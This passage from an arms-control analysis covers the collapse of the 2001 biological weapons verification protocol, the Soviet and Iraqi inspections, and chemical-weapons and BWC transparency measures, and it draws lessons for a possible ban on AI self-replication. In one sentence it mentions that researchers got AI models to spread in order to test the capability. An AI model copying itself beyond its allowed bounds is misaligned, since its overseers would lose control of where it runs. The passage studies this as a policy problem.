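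These visits would have been rare. The organisation could make no more than 120 visits of all kinds a year, and no state would receive more than seven transparency visits. Pearson, Dando and Sims of the University of Bradford, the protocol's most thorough defenders, assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide and calculated that 3.6 per cent of them, or 90, would get a transparency visit each year. At this rate, a facility would wait about 28 years on average for a visit and have about a 17 per cent chance (1 − 0.964⁵) of getting at least one within five years.

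If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, another state could ask for clarification. The declaring state would have 30 days to answer in writing, and a meeting would follow if the answer did not settle the matter. The head of the organisation could then suggest that the state offer a visit. If it offered none within 21 days, the council could impose a visit. According to Rissanen, this would take a two-thirds majority if there was no consensus. The same steps could apply to a site that a state had left off its list, but that state could choose a looser process of consultation instead.

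A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a facility or of an area where someone might have released a biological agent. Western governments wanted every investigation to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while many developing countries wanted each one to require the council's approval. Tóth applied the first rule to some cases and the second to the others.

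| Subject of the investigation | Rule | Votes that would decide it if all 51 members voted |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Starts only if a majority approves | 26 in favour to start |
| Alleged attack on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters object | 39 against to stop |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority objects | 26 against to stop |
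| Disease outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds object | 34 against to stop |
| Disease outbreak on another state's territory | Starts only if a majority approves | 26 in favour to start |

The draft protocol made investigations hardest to start in the cases that most resembled a hidden weapons programme. A government suspicious of a foreign laboratory, or of an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, would have needed a majority of the council to agree before inspectors could visit.

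No single country could have vetoed an investigation on the council, but even after a successful vote, the country under investigation could have blocked much of it on the ground. For a facility, it would have had up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after notification to let the team in. It could then have used managed access, covering equipment or limiting inspectors' time in a room to protect unrelated secrets. It could also have refused sampling and made the final decision on where inspectors went, although under Tóth's text it was supposed to make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in some other way.

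### From July to December 2001

The American delegation said almost nothing at the session in April and May, while President George W. Bush's new administration reviewed the policy. The press was already predicting that the administration would reject the protocol. When the group met again on 23 July, speakers for more than 50 states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement.

On 25 July the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not accept the text "even with changes". He objected to the whole approach, so redrafting would not help. The State Department published his speech as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). He told reporters the same day that states remained bound by the convention with or without a protocol (*Mahley News Conference on Biological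 Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Most delegations saw no point in negotiating without the United States. They spent the rest of the session on a report of their work, but failed to agree on it because they were divided over whether it should blame Washington. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* also records a dispute over whether the change of president had mattered. A State Department official said that the review had found 37 problems with the draft, and Secretary of State Colin Powell thought that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, answered that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

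The Ad Hoc Group still had its mandate, and many governments hoped that a review conference in November would give it work to do. By then, anthrax letters sent through the American mail had killed five people. On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead, but no other country supported the proposal.

A European official told Brugger that the proposal came "out of the blue", and another called it sabotage (*BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). An American official replied that the conference was already failing because Iran and others would not accept language about countries that violated the treaty. He said the European Union had used the proposal as an excuse. The delegates suspended the conference for a year. When they returned in November 2002, they adopted a single decision, a programme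 of yearly meetings until 2006 (Sims, 2003, *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*).

### Would the protocol have caught anyone?

Mahley mainly argued that the system would detect very little. The US government estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites relevant to the convention, and they changed constantly. States would declare what amounted to a random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, and these countries were the least likely to be building weapons. The US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

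*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) goes through Mahley's speech almost line by line. It cites national surveys in which Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Negotiators had picked the categories of facilities for their relevance, not at random. The paper also objects that Mahley measured the protocol against an ideal when he should have compared it with the convention alone, which requires no declarations and allows no facility inspections.

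The two sets of figures are compatible because Mahley was counting all the places where a violator could work, while Pearson and colleagues were counting only those a state would have to declare. A government with a secret programme would naturally put it at a site it did not have to declare. Pearson and colleagues came close to conceding this when they wrote that a state planning to violate the ban would probably not join the protocol. Inspectors would then spend their time in states that were complying with the ban.

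Their comparison with the convention alone is more persuasive. Even a false declaration can be useful, because other governments can check it against their own intelligence. If a satellite image or a defector reveals a large laboratory that is missing from a country's declaration, the omission is itself a breach, and other states can demand an explanation without first proving that anyone made a weapon there.

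Much of the dispute was about the standard for verification. The American government considered a treaty verifiable only if others could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a serious military threat. A defence of the protocol published by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, accepted that the protocol could not meet this standard and said it had not been designed to. The 1994 mandate refers to strengthening the convention and doesn't mention detecting violations.

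Pearson and colleagues' sharpest criticism was that the United States had itself helped to weaken the protocol. It had successfully argued for declaring fewer biodefence and production sites. As late as February 2001, it proposed that field investigators should view certain areas only from outside the buildings, and that the host could refuse them samples. Five months later, Mahley criticised other delegations for trying to restrict investigations. This is good evidence that the United States was inconsistent, but the protocol would still have been weak, regardless of who was responsible.

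In November, Under Secretary of State John Bolton added that the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor", since they could point to their membership as proof of innocence. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) replied that a violator who joined would run more risk of exposure than before, and noted that the United States had not used the convention's existing procedures against the countries Bolton accused. A journalist in Geneva repeatedly asked Bolton whether the United States would use them, and got no answer.

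### Biodefence and trade secrets

The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Mahley said that declarations and visits could reveal the programme's secrets, while the exemptions would let a violator hide work at sites it did not have to declare. He argued that widening the declarations to close that gap would make the risk to secrets unacceptable.

Pearson and colleagues answered that the protocol did not require anyone to disclose national security information or weaknesses in their defences. Other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted the provisions, and the United States already published more about its work than any other country. They also quoted an article guaranteeing each state's right to conduct defensive research. This guarantee does not address the objection, because a government can be free to do research and still be unable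 to keep it secret. The other governments' acceptance of the provisions is better evidence that the risk was tolerable, although they had less to lose.

The US government was worried about commercial secrets as well. A visitor who learned a plant's total capacity might work out the size of its market, and the layout of the equipment could reveal how the plant kept costs down. Mahley also feared that a company that covered its machinery to protect this information would appear to be hiding a weapon.

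The rebuttal is strongest here because governments had tested such visits. Between 1996 and 2000 they reported 11 practice visits to vaccine plants, drug companies and two biodefence sites, in countries including Brazil, Switzerland and Iran. Pearson and colleagues say these showed that the risk to secrets was minimal. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had not lost any sensitive information through inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He was confident then that the country could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol took effect.

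Pearson and colleagues also contrasted the maximum of seven visits a year with the 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration carried out. The numbers show that the burden on industry would have been small. But American companies trust a domestic regulator with information they would not show to a foreign inspector, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the visits would have put their secrets at risk.

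A practice visit is also an easy test, since the host has nothing to hide and has usually volunteered. The visits protected the host's secrets largely because the host decided what the visitors saw, and a host with a weapons programme would have had the same control. Mahley said that transparency visits had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a guilty site. That is probably too strong, but the rules that addressed his concern about secrets did make detection harder. Giving visitors more access would have made detection easier but put more secrets at risk.

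Why the protocol collapsed is a separate question from how much inspectors can learn when a host country gives them real access. The inspections in Iraq and Russia in the 1990s are better evidence on the second question than the negotiations in Geneva.

### The objections behind the American one

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits for years. Tóth's text made them a large concession, exempting many large producers of drugs and antibiotics from random visits until the protocol's first review, which could be five years away. Ward points out that a state no longer needs a stockpile, because it can take over a legitimate plant and grow a substantial quantity of agent within days. The exemption left a large gap in verification because it covered some of the plants with the greatest capacity to do this. The United States rejected the text even though industry got much of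 what it wanted, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

The worst dispute between rich and poor countries was over trade. Western governments coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts sales of equipment and materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. China, Iran, Pakistan and others saw it as a club that kept medical technology from developing countries and wanted the protocol to replace it.

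Under one proposal, a country that refused an export would have had to defend the refusal before a panel of experts, whose ruling would be binding. Ward objected that the country could win only by revealing its intelligence about the buyer. Italy asked the sponsors whether they would let an international body overrule their decisions about national security. Tóth left the proposal out of his draft and asked states only to review their export controls and report on them. The European Union thought even his provision for consultations on trade went too far, while Iran and Pakistan complained that he had offered too little.

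Other governments objected to the inspections themselves. Russia wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological agent" and to set quantities that any facility could lawfully keep. Ward suspected that Russia wanted legal cover for a continuing weapons programme, because a state could then work with quantities below the threshold whatever its purpose. Russia and China both opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security, and Iran wanted the protocol to take effect only after 50 listed countries with advanced biotechnology had ratified it. On 4 May seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the rolling text with its 1,400 brackets.

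Ward concludes from this that the talks would have failed even without American opposition. He served in the American delegation until February 2001, so he has an obvious interest in saying so, and there is evidence against his conclusion. Rissanen saw the resistance soften in the last week of the May session, when critics of the composite text began to discuss its contents. An official close to the July talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol.

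That support may have carried little risk, however. Reports of an American rejection had circulated for three months, so a government with doubts could praise the text in July and probably never be bound by it. The Arms Control Association's later history of the talks, *The Limits of Modest Progress*, describes the hard-line developing countries as no keener on a protocol than Washington appeared to be.

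Jez Littlewood, whose insider history Tucker reviewed in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, judged that the protocol was "not as close to completion" as some people claimed afterwards. This seems right. The American rejection ended the talks, but it also meant that several other governments never had to choose between their demands and a treaty. Some of them have since called for the negotiations to resume but have said little about how their own positions delayed the first attempt.

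The consensus rule gave each of these governments a veto. Sims argued in June 2001 that the 40 to 50 states that liked the text should sign it anyway, although he expected Russia and China to stay out if the United States did. Such a protocol would not have covered the largest biodefence programme or the countries under most suspicion.

### A borrowed model

Negotiators had taken much of the protocol's design from the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, which requires declarations and has an organisation in The Hague to carry out routine inspections. Mahley said in July 2001 that this model was "seriously flawed" for biology. Only a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognisable because those substances are toxic and corrosive. The existence of an undeclared plant would be enough to raise suspicion. But almost any sizeable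 biological laboratory could do weapons work.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the two treaties overlap, since both cover toxins, and that the chemical treaty does not require every capable plant to declare itself either. They could have strengthened this reply with their own figures. For 2000, the chemical inspectorate planned only six inspections among about 5,500 plants making ordinary organic chemicals, or roughly one plant in a thousand. It planned to inspect a far larger share of the sites that handled the more dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists. The chemical treaty therefore works best when there are few relevant sites, and it has much the same trouble as the protocol in an industry with many plants.

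Western governments also disagreed about which model to follow. The European Union wanted something close to the verification system for chemical weapons, while parts of the American government wanted a much smaller protocol focused on investigating specific suspicions. Ward describes a struggle within the American government from 1995 to 2000 that left the United States unable to lead. Dando and Whitby (2025) still expect that successfully strengthening the convention will require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

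### What would recur

Three causes are most specific to biology: a weapon is easy to grow from a tiny sample, many laboratories could do it, and an attack or accident is hard to tell from a natural outbreak. The second applies only partly to AI, because large data centres are as easy to recognise as the plants that make chemical precursors, while home computers are even harder to list than Mahley's laboratories.

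Other causes were specific to 2001. The new U.S. administration distrusted multilateral treaties, Western governments were divided, and the coming review conference had set a deadline. If Harris is right, a different president would have accepted the text. But these circumstances probably affected when and how the talks ended more than whether they succeeded. The U.S. government's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism* records that in December 2009, even under a president much friendlier to treaties, the United States told the other members that it would "not seek to revive negotiations on a verification protocol".

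The remaining causes would be problems for any ban on a dual-use technology, meaning one with both permitted and forbidden uses. Inspectors need access that companies and armed forces want to refuse. Violators can work at undeclared sites. Governments under suspicion help write the rules and can block them when decisions require consensus. Defensive research requires some of the forbidden activity; Palisade Research and Anthropic, for example, had to get models to spread in order to study whether the models could do it. The export dispute also has a parallel in AI, since the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and China could well ask for relief in return for letting inspectors in.

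Negotiators of a replication ban could avoid one mistake that governments made in 1994, when they agreed on a mandate for the biological weapons protocol without agreeing on how likely the system should be to catch a violator. In 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, saying it would not detect violations, and supporters replied that it was never meant to detect them.

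## What did inspectors find at biological sites?

American and British officials visited institutes in the Soviet Union and then Russia between 1991 and 1994, while UN inspectors were searching Iraq. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both made biological weapons after signing the convention, and officials in both countries lied to the visitors. The inspectors still learned a good deal, contrary to Mahley's 2001 claim that visitors would learn almost nothing at a guilty site. This was usually because they had information from another source before they arrived.

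### A civilian cover

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that look after the convention as its depositaries. In 1973, a year after signing it, Moscow set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical work but developed and produced biological weapons. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits, described how outsiders got to see it in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

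The first public sign of the programme was the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern. The researchers needed interviews, local records and weather reports, which they could not collect properly while the Soviet Union existed.

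American and British intelligence agencies had an impressive file on the Soviet programme by the mid-1980s, according to Kelly, but senior politicians took it up only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in late 1989. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had said. In 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat's sites.

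### Four institutes

The invitation came without conditions, but the governments then bargained over the sites, the length of the visits, the size of the team, recording equipment and vaccinations. The delay gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, all of which Pasechnik knew well.

At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, which are sealed rooms for testing how germs behave in air. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to researching smallpox, a disease eradicated more than a decade earlier, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said that the aerosol chambers were for agricultural projects and that the enclosed milling machines, which can grind dried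 germs into a fine powder, were for salt.

Each piece of equipment had some innocent use. The team was suspicious because the pieces made sense together only as a weapons programme, and because Pasechnik had already told the British what the equipment was for. Without his account, the team would have had much less reason to reject the explanations they were given. They could not work with documents, and they had to argue about taking samples. Kelly concluded that the visits confirmed the intelligence but never produced a "smoking gun".

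A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed after moving to the United States that Soviet officials had deceived the team both before and during the visits. Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side.

### Reciprocal visits and military sites

By the end of 1990 the Soviet Union was asking to visit American sites in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons programme the United States ended in 1969. The team saw derelict filling lines and run-down storage bunkers, and claimed the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

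In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia made the visits more formal with the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive work and agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for trade secrets. Visitors would give 24 hours' notice, and visits would come in batches of four.

The American and British teams made their first set of visits in October 1993 and January 1994. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but Russia insisted on a legal definition of a "site", so the teams could enter a neighbouring building only by using another of their four visits. They still found evidence of weapons work since 1975 at three places, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

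Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the teams into two of its American sites. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but the drug industry's anger contributed to America's rejection of the protocol in 2001. A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians said they suspected the firm of making anthrax, when it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for and showed that it had done nothing forbidden.

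Biopreparat was a peripheral part of the Soviet programme. The core was in military institutes, which the agreement's visits did not cover, and the three governments spent most of their later meetings arguing about access to them. Russia wanted rules that would define sites narrowly, limit each visit to two days and require both sides to agree on the visit's purpose. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave nothing in return until October, when its presentation fell far short of what they expected.

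The talks petered out. Russia's foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state in April 1996 and got no answer. The visits had produced evidence that the Soviet Union violated the convention from 1975 to 1991, but they could not establish whether Russia had stopped.

Kelly regarded the demand for reciprocity as the first step in the failure. The United States and Britain wanted to investigate one country's violation, and by agreeing to equal visits they let Russia turn the inquiry into an exchange of accusations. But he also accepted that reciprocity kept the process going. Soviet officials had to persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners, which was easier when they could say that the Americans would have to do the same.

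### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991 and was in no position to demand return visits. The UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept an oil embargo in place. The council also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors could arrive without notice, question staff, install cameras and fly their own surveillance aircraft. For four years Iraq admitted only to a small military biological research programme, in which it said ten people had produced ten basic papers.

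The inspectors made progress by studying what Iraq had bought. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections and a weapons programme uses by the tonne. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought a very large quantity, which Iraq said was for hospitals. In an April 1995 report, the commission compared the purchase with the hospitals' needs (United Nations, 1995).

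| Step in the accounting | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Medium imported by the agency in 1988 | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Hospitals' total use, from Iraq's own declarations | Under 200 kg a year |
| Time hospitals would need to use up the shipment | About 195 years |
| Manufacturer's guarantee | 4 to 5 years |
| Medium that inspectors found in storage | About 22,000 kg |
| Medium still missing | About 17,000 kg |

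Iraq said somebody had made a one-off mistake with the order. It claimed that the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. But even if hospitals had taken everything they used from 1988 to 1994 out of this shipment, they would have used less than 1.4 tonnes. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost their stocks, although tonnes of the same medium were in storage in good condition.

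Other details were hard to reconcile with hospital use. Growth medium spoils quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of up to a kilogram, but these imports had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most but included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. The Ministry of Health had kept buying small quantities through its own import division. Iraq produced delivery documents to support its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

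A gap in the accounts does not prove that anyone made a weapon. The commission concluded in April only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material to produce biological agents. Its case also relied on Iraq's equipment purchases, including a dryer that could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading germs through the air. Foreign suppliers provided further information, and one potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, though Iraq denied this.

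Much of the suspicion fell on Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. The design included expensive air filters of a kind used for work with infectious material, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for one of the plant's fermenters. UNSCOM's belief that the plant had made weapons grew stronger when it tried to account for equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the later British investigation into the Iraq war. By spring 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the plant, but they could not show what it had made in 1990.

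### One admission and one defection

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced two agents in quantity at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. The missing growth medium had made its earlier account untenable. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) shows that sanctions were also a reason for the admission. A month before it, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had offered to address the biological question if Iraq saw good prospects of getting them lifted.

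The replacement was partly false as well. When the inspectors read a draft declaration later in July, they strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium. Any such accounting has this weakness, because a government that knows the size of the gap can write a false account to fit it.

On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted on 4 August and described a much larger programme. It said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin, a fungal poison, and deployed them at four locations in January 1991. It now declared it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

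On 20 August an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm that he said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding the information, and it made its main disclosures before he had told the inspectors anything. The commission's chairman met him only afterwards, on the way home through Jordan.

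In December UNSCOM reported that the new material, especially the admission of an offensive programme, confirmed what it had "for a considerable time believed". It never completed its accounting of the programme. It judged that there was no firm basis for either side of a material balance, which compares what Iraq had acquired with what it had used, lost or destroyed (United Nations, 1999). Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in secret in 1991, but its statements about such destruction were unreliable. It had claimed to destroy 89 missiles that year when the real number was 83, apparently to hide that it had been building its own engines.

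This took a large effort in one country. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its operating costs for all types of weapon were on course to reach $100 million by the end of the year, not counting staff, equipment and services lent by governments.

### Routine chemical inspections

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree to admit inspectors, without a war or an embargo to force them. The convention has been in force since 1997 and had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

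For industry, the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. The first covers nerve and blister agents and other high-risk chemicals, the second covers their key ingredients, and the third covers toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry uses widely. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals. States declare plants that exceed set thresholds, and inspectors check some of them. *The OPCW at five* (Mathews, 2002) lists the inspections planned for 2002: 18 for the first schedule, 40 for the second, 42 for the third and 32 for the other plants.

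Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, also pointed out that Iraq had used plants of the last two kinds to make chemical weapons in the 1980s. It is therefore unsafe for inspectors to neglect the categories that look least dangerous, even though these contain the most plants. By October 2002 inspectors had recorded eight cases in which they could not enter parts of a Schedule 2 site, and five in which they could not see the records they needed. The OPCW and the states concerned later resolved all of these cases.

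### How managed access works

Managed access is meant to protect unrelated secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question. The draft biological protocol allowed it, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets out its methods mainly for challenge inspections. Under the convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit how many buildings inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. Under both texts, a host that withholds access must try to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

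The inspectors' right to choose which buildings they enter greatly affects their chance of finding forbidden work. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and they may enter five. If the forbidden work is in one building, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. If it is spread across four, they have about a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one of them. A host that could choose the five buildings would reduce both chances to zero.

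Instruments can protect secrets too. Mathews described analytical equipment with "blinded" software, which reports only whether a sample contains a chemical relevant to the convention. A company can then prove that it is not making nerve agent without revealing its recipe. But the software could recognise only chemicals in its database, and in 2002 the database lacked data for most members of the chemical families on the schedules.

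Kelly's teams tried similar methods in Russia, where they failed. He thought managed access needs a high level of cooperation, because inspectors will judge a covered machine by how far they trust the person explaining it. Evans Medical, in Liverpool, had good reason to help its visitors reach the right answer, but the directors at Obolensk wanted to mislead theirs and used the same rules to hide evidence.

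### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters vote, or 31 of its 41 members. The draft biological protocol instead required a vote to start an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and must let it inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival. The team then has up to 84 hours to inspect.

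No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request had become public by November 2026. The closest recent case concerned the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported that scientists in five European countries had identified a rare neurotoxin. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the convention to demand clarification from Russia, a milder step than an inspection. Russia replied eight days later, and France was still pursuing the matter in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

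The inspectorate keeps training for challenge inspections, but many states have not made the arrangements needed for one at short notice. At the end of May 2025, 51 states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. Instead of requesting challenge inspections, governments have asked the OPCW for improvised missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018, when it bombed Syria after a chemical attack in Douma.

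Governments probably hesitate to issue a challenge because they may have to reveal an intelligence source to choose the right building, and because the accused state can claim to be innocent if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody has used this power in 29 years, so it offers little evidence of what inspectors would find.

Syria also shows that a false declaration can go uncorrected for years. It joined the convention in 2013, and the inspectorate came to doubt what it had declared. Access improved greatly after the Assad government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that in the year from March 2025, inspectors visited 20 locations and received more than 50,000 pages of documents from Syria's new authorities. In June 2026 those authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the old declaration, according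 to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). By September they had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

### What the discoveries depended on

Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Syria corrected its declaration more than 12 years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only under a new government. Iraq resisted inspectors for four years, even though they had more power than any arms control treaty has given inspectors. In all three cases, outsiders suspected a violation long before they could describe it in any detail.

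Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can make progress without a defector, since it admitted to an offensive programme five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected. Inspectors relied heavily on trade records, and they had two advantages that an ordinary treaty may not provide. Foreign governments and suppliers helped the commission find out what Iraq had bought or tried to buy, and the embargo put pressure on Iraq to explain those dealings. Even so, Iraq admitted to filling bombs and warheads only after the defection.

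Copying an AI model takes no new raw material. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to growth medium, and tracking them would help only with models too large to run on computers people already own. Defectors could help more. A state or company that built a replicator in secret would need engineers, and one of them might defect and tell a foreign government, as Pasechnik did. A defector is much less likely to expose one person working alone with an open-weight model.

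## What have confidence-building measures achieved?

Foreign visitors entered the Soviet institutes by invitation, and UN inspectors entered Iraq's plants because Iraq had lost a war. Normally, BWC members have relied on confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are yearly reports by each government on its own laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, with no visits to check them.

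These measures are older than the protocol talks and remained in place after the talks collapsed in 2001. The members agreed on the first four in 1986, widened the exchange in 1991 and last revised it in 2011. This history comes from *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat. It suggests that the 1996 review conference may have left the measures alone because negotiators were already considering a stronger version for the protocol. The next conference, in 2001 and 2002, never agreed on a final declaration and so took no decision on them.

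### The forms

A government's return is due at the UN by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. Filing is a political commitment rather than a legal one, since the treaty does not mention the returns, but the review conferences, held about every five years, have repeatedly called on all members to file them.

| Form | Since | What a government reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
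| A | 1986, with biodefence added in 1991 | Laboratories with the highest safety standards or a specialism directly related to the convention; its biodefence programme | Its military laboratories in other countries |
| B | 1986 | Outbreaks of disease that seem to depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks that look normal |
| C | 1986 | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | Research that nobody publishes |
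| E | 1991 | Laws, regulations and other measures | A description of what the laws require |
| F | 1991 | Past research programmes, offensive or defensive | Current offensive work |
| G | 1991 | Plants that make vaccines for people | Plants that make vaccines for animals |

Form D covered contacts between scientists until the members dropped it in 2011. A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each of the other forms.

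Several of the gaps in the table come from governments' proposals for new questions. Russia wants a form on military biological work abroad, which fits its accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. It also wants form G to cover animal vaccines, which is sensible because a factory that grows bacteria for cattle vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

Form F is the only form that deals with offensive work, and it covers past work. A government that is running a banned programme therefore never has to answer a direct question about it. It can list a plague laboratory on form A and describe the laboratory's vaccine research without mentioning any weapons work.

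### Who reads the answers

Each government chooses whether to publish its return or restrict it to other members. In August 2025, about 65 per cent of that year's returns were restricted, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Members can read all returns, including restricted ones, on a website that holds more than 2,300 going back to 1987. Until 2006, they received each year's returns on paper, typically more than 1,000 untranslated pages in a mix of six languages.

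Few governments seem to read each other's returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled officials who handle the convention for their governments, and about 60 answered. Only 7 per cent, or roughly four people, said they regularly read other countries' returns. Another 34 per cent sometimes did, 30 per cent hardly ever and 29 per cent never. The sample was informal, and it covered foreign ministry contacts rather than intelligence analysts, who may read the returns closely and would not tell a UN workshop about it. Still, the officials polled cared enough about the convention to come to Geneva.

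The members have not authorised the support unit to analyse what the returns contain. It can count them and report who filed. In August 2025 Switzerland supported a proposal that the unit should also compile factual information from the returns. Iran asked where that information would come from and insisted that the unit should not use open sources. That restriction would prevent the unit from comparing a return with published research or news reports.

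A government that files nothing faces no penalty. The unit sends a reminder three months before the deadline, and the statistics later show which governments did not file. Before 2006, UN staff had no explicit authority even to send reminders. Under the draft protocol, a state that kept withholding its declarations could have lost its vote.

No official is responsible for checking whether a government's return is false. Another member that spots an error can ask about it or use the convention's consultation and complaint procedures, which governments have seldom used. Leaving a laboratory out of a return is also less serious than leaving it out of a declaration under the protocol would have been, because omitting it from a return does not by itself break a legal obligation. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told the members in August 2025 that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a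 substitute for verification". In an earlier briefing, *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), he called them the convention's only formal tool for promoting transparency.

### Who files

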